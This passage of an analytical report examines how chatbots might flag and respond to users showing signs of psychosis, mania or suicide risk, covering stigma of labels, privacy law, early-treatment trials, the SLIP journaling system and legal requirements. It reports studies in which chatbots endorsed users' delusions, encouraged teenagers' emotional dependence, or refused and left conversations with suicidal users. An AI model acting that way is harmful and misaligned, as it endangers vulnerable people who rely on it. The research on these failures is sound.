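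Koren, Radin-Gilboa and colleagues (2018) ran a cleaner test in *Can the stigmatizing risks of the 'at-risk' state be reduced by relabeling*. They noted that doctors say "high-risk pregnancy", not "miscarriage risk syndrome", and proposed naming the ability at risk instead of the feared illness. In their first experiment, 125 adults read about a teenager with either "psychosis risk" or "high-risk reality testing", meaning a risk to the ability to tell what is real. In the second, 254 mental health professionals saw either "attenuated psychosis" or "reality-testing loss". In both, readers who saw the new names expressed more hope and thought the teenager more likely to seek help. The severity of the symptoms described made no detectable difference. These were pilot studies, and an unfamiliar name could lose its advantage once people learn what it refers to.

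"AI psychosis" has the drawbacks of the older labels and adds an unproven claim about cause. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) puts the term in quotation marks in its headline. Its summary refers to "AI-induced psychological harm", which avoids the diagnosis but keeps the causal claim. Moore and colleagues, who studied the donated chat logs, use "delusional spirals", a term for a pattern in a conversation.

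The popular term helps worried relatives, who can search for it and find other families. But it would be a poor name for a warning state, because a reviewer who opened a file marked "psychosis" would start with a diagnosis that the monitor could not make.

### Hidden states and visible ones

A user who never learns of a warning state can't be ashamed of it, so the clinical findings on self-image don't apply directly, but the state can still affect them. The chatbot might become guarded about harmless subjects for no apparent reason. If the company stores the state, a mistake could influence answers months later, and parents, police or a court might learn of it. A user who doesn't know about the state also can't correct it, for example by explaining that the alarming messages came from a novel.

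Showing users their warning state lets them object to it, but it may also teach them what to hide. There is little direct evidence on how people react when they learn that a monitor has flagged them. The closest evidence is the complaints about OpenAI's router, but those came from unusually engaged users.

The November 2026 survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives indirect evidence from a more vulnerable group. It covered 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to a chatbot, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Another 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent feared that being hospitalized would leave nobody to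 look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

If those fears extended to chatbots, concealment could cause a monitor to miss many people in danger. Suppose 21% of people in danger stopped mentioning it because they knew the chatbot could alert someone. A monitor that detected 92% of those who did write about it would detect only 73% of everyone in danger (0.79 × 92%). A better classifier could not find the 21%, because they would have written nothing for it to detect.

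The survey also asked people to rank six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. Connecting the user to a human immediately divided them, with 22% ranking it first and 25% last. The researchers then compared three replies that kept the conversation going with three that offered crisis resources or a handover. They subtracted the average rank of the second set from that of the first, so a positive score favours resources or a handover:

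| Participants | Preference for resources or a handover |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

The people most likely to receive such a response were the least keen on it, but their average score was near zero, which indicates almost no preference rather than opposition to help. Participants also rated a chatbot's ability to detect a crisis as important, at 4.2 out of 5, so many may accept monitoring but worry about what follows. They were answering about an imaginary user, and people may react differently when the flag concerns them.

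A badly handled flag could cut some people off from their only source of support. About 16% of participants said they had no support other than AI, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

### How the law treats an inferred state

European law gives health data special protection, even when a company has inferred the information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. In 2024, it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy medicines counts as health data even if the medicines are only probably for that customer. By that reasoning, a stored score indicating that a user is probably suicidal would very likely count too.

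This makes it hard to run a secret monitor lawfully on the basis of consent, since users can't explicitly agree to something nobody has explained to them. An exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. The GDPR also gives people rights to see, correct and sometimes delete their data, and it restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. That restriction would probably cover an automatic report to the police but not a more careful reply. The EU's AI Act adds little here, because its rules on emotion recognition cover systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, not typed text.

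In the United States, protection depends more on who holds the information. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a company offering a general chatbot. HIPAA can therefore protect a sentence about suicide in a therapist's notes but not the same sentence in a chat log. The Federal Trade Commission can act when a company breaks its privacy promises. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over claims that it had shared users' health information with advertisers. Some states go further, including Washington, whose My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data and lets people see and delete it.

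Neither system prevents a warning state from being used in court. American federal courts protect what patients tell a licensed psychotherapist, but that privilege does not ordinarily cover conversations with a chatbot. The Raine family's complaint already uses internal moderation scores to support the family's claim against the company. In a custody dispute, a similar score could be used against the person it describes.

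### Weighing the remedies

One proposal is to label the conversation or the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user. A reviewer can check a label such as "The chatbot has repeatedly agreed with an unlikely claim". This works for mild states, but not when a user is suicidal and the chatbot is behaving properly. And if the label is stored and follows the user's account into the next conversation, it becomes a label on the person. Yang's findings also suggest that a reviewer who reads the messages may react to the symptoms however the file is labelled.

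Letting states expire limits how long an old mistake can influence new conversations. But deleting the record could remove evidence that a company ignored a crisis. A company could stop the chatbot from using a state after a few weeks while keeping a locked copy for audits and legal claims. That would protect the user from outdated judgements by the chatbot, but the copy would still be subject to court orders. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

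Explaining the monitoring in advance has support among the people it would affect. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rated openness about the limits of privacy at 4.3 out of 5, above emotional warmth. A useful notice would cover what can make the chatbot more cautious, when a human may read the conversation, and who else might hear about it. Some users would then hide more, but others might hide less if they learned that mentioning suicidal thoughts doesn't automatically bring the police. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, but a company could find out by giving different groups of users different explanations and comparing what they disclose.

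Telling a user that they have been flagged needs more care than giving a general explanation. The young people in Woodberry's study heard about their risk from clinicians who adapted what they said to each person and could answer questions. An automatic message saying that a user shows signs of psychosis would do neither. If the message instead says what has changed, for example that the chatbot will stop treating a theory as proven, the user can dispute the change without being given a diagnosis.

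Correction is the hardest remedy to design. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest summaries that let users inspect, correct or delete what the chatbot has kept. This suits factual errors, such as a note that mistakes a fictional character's overdose for the user's own, but it suits judgements about risk less well because people can be wrong about their own condition. In Woodberry's study, five of the 30 people who had already been told of their risk did not believe it. Someone with a firm delusion would probably delete an accurate warning, and someone planning suicide might delete one even knowing it was accurate.

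A company could let users correct facts freely and add their own account beside a disputed judgement, but not erase the judgement at once. A human reviewer would have to read that account before anyone contacted a relative or the police, unless the danger was immediate. The user's objection could supply context the monitor lacked, though it would not prove the monitor wrong.

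## What the system does in each state

Clinicians who use staging treat people more gently at earlier stages because most of them will not get worse. Suppose 15 of 100 people at clinical high risk would become psychotic within a year, and a treatment prevents five of those cases. The other 95 take the treatment without that benefit, so its side effects need to be mild. Antipsychotic drugs can cause weight gain and drowsiness, which are hard to justify when so few people benefit. European guidance, as van der Gaag and colleagues describe it, recommends starting with the least restrictive treatment, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A chatbot's mildest response would likewise reach the most people, and few of them would be in danger.

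### Trials of early treatment

Researchers disagree about whether early treatment prevents psychosis. Minichino, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing psychosis in people at clinical high risk*, pooled 24 randomised trials with 3,236 people. The table gives the risk of psychosis at 12 months for the treatments they could pool. An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment, and a range that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

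| Treatment | Trials | Odds ratio | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 9 | 0.64 | 0.39–1.06 |
| Antipsychotics | 3 | 0.87 | 0.32–2.32 |
| Omega-3 fatty acids | 4 | 0.72 | 0.14–3.69 |
| CBT plus risperidone, an antipsychotic | 2 | 0.55 | 0.24–1.28 |

If 15% of people became psychotic without CBT, an odds ratio of 0.64 would mean that about 10% did with it, but the data are compatible with anything from 6% to 16%. CBT did look effective at 18 months, but only three trials reported results that late, and the three largest recent trials were not among them. *Preventive Treatments for Psychosis* reports that an earlier comparison, from 2018, found no reason to favour any treatment over the others or over placebo.

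Van der Gaag and colleagues read the same research more hopefully. They estimate the reduction from CBT at about 40% after 12 months, which would lower 15% to 9%. The two teams have almost the same best estimate and disagree mainly about which trials to count. Van der Gaag and colleagues object that Minichino's team included two trials whose therapy aimed mainly to improve daily functioning. But van der Gaag led one of the two trials they highlight as having the largest effects, and Minichino's team excluded the other for a high risk of bias.

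Most of these trials compared CBT with supportive counselling or case management. Minichino and colleagues suggest that this ordinary care may have become good enough to prevent some cases itself, leaving little room for a specialised therapy to do better. *Efficacy of preventative interventions for children and adolescents at clinical high risk* is consistent with this, since it compared treatment with placebo or no intervention and found moderate improvements in symptoms.

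McGorry, Mei and colleagues (2023) tested the staged approach directly in *A Sequential Adaptive Intervention Strategy Targeting Remission and Functional Recovery*. In their STEP trial, 342 people aged 12 to 25 first received six weeks of supportive counselling and help with practical problems. The researchers randomly assigned those who had not recovered to either 20 more weeks of the same support or CBT with case management. In a third step, people who were still unwell received CBT plus either an antidepressant or a placebo.

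Neither increase in treatment helped. At the end of the second step, 9.8% of the CBT group and 10.7% of the counselling group were in remission. The trial can't show that a well-delivered step up would fail, because nearly half of the participants left treatment during that step and therapists often departed from the CBT method. It also had no untreated group, so it can't show that the simple counselling worked. *Stepped care involving cognitive behavioral therapy for young people at clinical high-risk* (Chen, Ereshefsky and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to study another stepped programme in community clinics.

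The trials give some support for having a chatbot offer simple help early, but little reason to expect that a stronger response will work better just because a mild one has failed. Each stronger response needs its own justification, such as immediate danger.

### SLIP, a graded system in a journaling app

*SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) describes a graded system deployed in a Korean-language journaling app. The system, called Staged Layers of Intervention Protocol (SLIP), chooses one of three responses after a user submits a diary entry. "None" changes nothing. "Soft" adds a gentle check-in, such as asking whether the user is sleeping well and taking breaks. "Hard" shows crisis resources and logs an alert for the company's staff.

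SLIP reaches its decision in four steps:

1. **Scores.** A language model scores the entry from 1 to 5 for how vividly it expresses emotion and how much drive the story has. If both scores are 1, the response is hard. If both are at least 4.5, or either is 2 or lower, it is soft.
2. **Tags.** A companion system, ETHICS, attaches tags such as "exhaustion", "connection" or "hopelessness". A tag for suicide or self-harm raises the response to hard, and a milder warning tag raises none to soft.
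3. **Context.** If the scores suggest a risk pattern, a second model reads the entry for an innocent explanation. Only this step can lower the response, for example when someone is happily absorbed in a project.
4. **History.** The system looks back over seven days. Three days in a row at soft or above, or five days out of seven, make the response hard. So do swings between high energy and low engagement. A recent hard response also turns an otherwise clear day into a soft one.

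Kim calls the principle behind the tags "signals not labels". Each tag must rest on evidence in the text and describe what the entry shows rather than diagnose an illness. Users never see the system's internal classifications. A tag can still misdescribe an entry. In one cheerful entry, the Korean for "according to one's philosophy" contained the letters of the word for "abuse" and triggered a child-abuse tag, which further checks removed.

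In a small evaluation lasting about ten weeks, the app analysed 68 entries by ten users and ran the response rules on 36 of them. The rules returned "none" for 32 entries and "soft" for four, and never returned "hard". No real user had a confirmed crisis, so these entries can't show how well SLIP detects one.

Kim therefore added 91 entries by five fictional diarists. The system did not respond to any of the ten entries by a healthy, energetic writer, and it gave a hard response to five of the ten by a writer in crisis. It missed indirect statements such as wishing that tomorrow morning wouldn't come. A diarist with a history of trauma received 25 soft responses and one hard response across 31 entries. If those entries were daily, the three-day rule should have produced many more hard responses, so the seven-day history may not have been working in this test. The paper doesn't explain the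 discrepancy.

### Eight days of mania with no response

SLIP's main failure came from its other principle, "do not pathologize high energy". Kim didn't want SLIP to treat excitement about work as illness. But one fictional diarist showed signs of mania for eight days, sleeping two to four hours a night without feeling tired, spending more than $1,500 on impulse, making grandiose plans and stopping medication. SLIP gave no response on any of those days, and it tagged one of them "flow-state" after the diarist had slept two hours and made a $500 purchase.

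Several steps failed together. The emotion score never rose above 4, so the high-energy rule did not apply and the context check never ran. The cheerful tone kept a warning tag from taking effect. The history rule was no help either, because it counts only days that already have a response. SLIP first gave a hard response on day 20, after the diarist's mood had collapsed.

Kim then told the language model to look for three signs: grandiosity, impulsive spending and energy despite little sleep. The stages of SLIP stayed the same.

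| Model | Manic days with a response (of 8) | Healthy entries with a response (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 0 |

The larger models recovered most of the missed days, but the cost rose from $0.002 to $0.045 per entry and the time from 3 to 75 seconds. The result probably overstates the models' performance, because Kim chose the three signs after seeing the failure and tested them on the same diarist. With only ten healthy entries, the true false-alarm rate for GPT-5 could be as high as about 26%.

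The two aims conflict less than they appear to, because a question about sleep doesn't imply that someone is ill, and a healthy person can answer it in a sentence. SLIP could ask it without first determining whether the user was manic or having a good week.

### A ladder of responses

The table lists possible responses for the Watch, Concern and Urgent states from the earlier illustration, ordered from easiest to hardest to reverse. Like that illustration, the table is untested. If a user describes a suicide plan, the system should go straight to the Urgent responses.

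| Response | Earliest state | Who learns of the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Less agreement with the user's claims | Watch | Nobody |
| A question about sleep or other people | Watch | The user |
| A suggested break | Concern | The user |
| Crisis resources | Urgent | The user |
| Review by a person | Urgent | Company staff |
| An alert to a trusted contact | Urgent | Someone the user chose |
| A call to emergency services | Urgent, with imminent danger | Police or paramedics |

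The first response has the most experimental support. Clinicians treating psychosis try to acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could do the same in simulated 16-turn conversations. The user grew more distressed and eventually mentioned self-harm, suicidal thoughts or harming others. Each conversation had a matching version in which the user also held a delusion.

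One small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user to help in 37.2% of its last-phase replies in the version without a delusion, but in only 8.3% in the version with one. When asked to rate the user's distress, models gave nearly the same ratings for both versions, so they detected the distress even when they did not direct the user to help.

Aquilina and colleagues then gave four open models an extra step before each reply. Rating the user's distress made the models less likely to enable harm in ordinary conversations, with an odds ratio of 0.36. When a delusion was present, that ratio was multiplied by 2.69, giving 0.97, so the rating had almost no benefit. Only checking for a delusion and then writing guidance on how to reply significantly reduced agreement with delusions. A monitor should therefore give the chatbot both its finding and guidance on how to respond.

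The check was unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that contained none, and OLMo missed 80% of the real delusions. Summarising the conversation before replying made the models less likely to direct users to help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. This drop is a reason to test stored safety summaries for the same effect.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies without any extra step. Another simulation, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), also found large differences between products. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model slowed the conversation down. Developers may be able to build this first response into the model, so it doesn't depend on a warning state. But a model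 can overdo this response. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5.

The system can also disagree with a user without debating them. In conversations simulated by Shimgekar and colleagues, chatbots often tried to reason through a user's fear of being watched, and the delusional language still increased. The researchers did not test whether the reasoning caused the increase, but a long argument about the evidence may keep the user's attention on the fear. Asking how the user slept changes the subject to something they can act on.

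Asking the user about other people is useful only if the chatbot can handle the answer. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. An instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first and discourage emotional dependence cut failures on dependence from 54% to 15%. But when the teenager turned down outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots became more likely to encourage dependence. The instruction did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, which the chatbots still mishandled in 52% of cases. A mild state can change the tone of a conversation, but the crisis responses need separate instructions and tests.

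There is little direct evidence on whether suggesting a break helps. One argument for it is that starting a new conversation would remove the earlier history, unless the chatbot's memory brought it back. In *DelusionEval*, 100 extra messages of history raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, after allowing for the chatbot's own earlier behaviour. A break might also help someone sleep. But it could feel like a rejection to a person with nobody else to talk to, so the chatbot should suggest something to do next and make clear that they can return.

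Crisis resources help only if the person uses them. Morrin and colleagues point to research in which callers to crisis lines often improved while talking to someone. This suggests that a chatbot should offer to connect the user directly to a crisis line, or help write a first message, instead of repeating a phone number. The CARE simulations also found that when an upset user disengaged, advice had often come too early.

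The evidence for the last three responses is even weaker. A reviewer can recognise a novel or a joke that software misreads, and alerting a contact the user chose respects their wishes more than alerting a stranger, but neither is evidence that users are safer afterwards. Because a wrongful alert can do lasting harm, a company should find out what happened after its existing alerts and police referrals before it expands their use.

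### Refusing without leaving

Many chatbots refuse to continue when a conversation turns to suicide. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist walking out when a session gets difficult. In psychotherapy, ending treatment too early is associated with worse outcomes, and repairing a strained relationship with the therapist is associated with better ones. On crisis lines, an unplanned disconnection can interrupt efforts to calm the caller and arrange further help. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove that a particular chatbot rule does harm. People who leave therapy early may also have been doing badly already.

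Refusals are not rare in such conversations. In *DelusionEval*, an automatic classifier labelled 5.4% of all replies as refusals, and 13.6% of those in the test of whether chatbots validate a user's feelings about self-harm. The classifier did not measure whether the refusals also offered support.

A chatbot can refuse a request and keep talking. If a user asks how many tablets would be fatal, it can decline to answer, ask whether they have taken any, and stay in the conversation while the user contacts someone. Some Claude models have been able to end abusive conversations since August 2025, but Anthropic similarly tells them not to when the user may be at risk of harming themselves or others.

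### What companies do now

OpenAI uses most of these staged responses. It said in an April 2026 statement that ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, encourages distressed users to contact professionals or people they trust, and directs the most serious cases to emergency help. Software also flags conversations for trained reviewers, who can read the surrounding messages and look for patterns over time. The smaller number of cases that show signs of serious harm get a deeper investigation with structured criteria.

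OpenAI can alert parents and trusted contacts about a user's own distress, and it can report threats to other people to the police. It may make a police report even if the user has not stated a target, method and time. The statement describes no comparable way to alert anyone about a growing delusion that threatens nobody, like the Danish man's.

OpenAI lets users appeal if it bans them for planning violence. A ban stops a user from using ChatGPT to prepare an attack. If the user is delusional, it also ends the conversation in which someone might have noticed them getting worse, so whoever decides on the ban should also decide whom else to tell.

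Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude's app shows a banner with crisis resources when a classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm. It also published results from multi-turn conversations, but Morrin and colleagues note that these were overall rates, which don't show when Claude began to respond well. Character.AI took a less targeted approach in November 2025, ending open-ended chats for users under 18.

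### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

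New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Users, including adults, must be reminded every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

Both laws require companies to provide crisis resources, but neither requires them to act on milder signs. The reminders depend on how long the user has been talking, regardless of the user's condition, so a teenager who discusses homework for three hours must get one, but a teenager who becomes convinced of a secret mission in two hours need not.

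From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean good detection, many false alarms or many users. The report would be more informative if it also included how many people accepted the help and a sample of cases the system missed.

### Returning to the ordinary state

STEP offers some guidance on when a warning state should end. It counted someone as in remission only if they met the criteria at two assessments in a row, first two weeks apart and later three or four months apart. Even so, among people who recovered in the first step, 65% of those who continued counselling and 58% of those who only had check-ups had relapsed within a year. Each group had only about 15 people, so the difference between them means little.

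Remission was still a good sign. An estimated 3.3% of people who reached it at any point became psychotic within the year, compared with 17.4% of those who did not. A monitor can therefore lower its warning level after sustained improvement, but it should respond quickly if the signs return. There is less reason to keep asking whether someone is all right, since continued counselling did not clearly prevent relapse.

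SLIP steps down gradually by giving a soft response on clear days after a recent hard one. As written, though, this rule could trap a user. Suppose someone has a crisis on Monday and writes ordinary entries from Tuesday onwards:

| Day | Response to the entry alone | Response after the history check |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Hard | Hard |
| Tuesday | None | Soft, because of Monday |
| Wednesday | None | Soft, then hard after three days in a row |

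If the system counts its own precautionary responses, Wednesday's hard response extends the warning for another week, and this can repeat. To prevent this, the history rule should count only the responses that the user's entries would have triggered on their own.

The responses should then end in reverse order. After a suicidal crisis, the chatbot could stop showing crisis resources once the user has given specific reasons to think the danger has passed, while still taking care with questions about medicines. After a delusion, it could go back to discussing the user's ideas freely but still decline to confirm the original claim. An alert to a relative or the police can't be withdrawn in the same way, so the company should tell whoever received it if a reviewer later finds it was a mistake.
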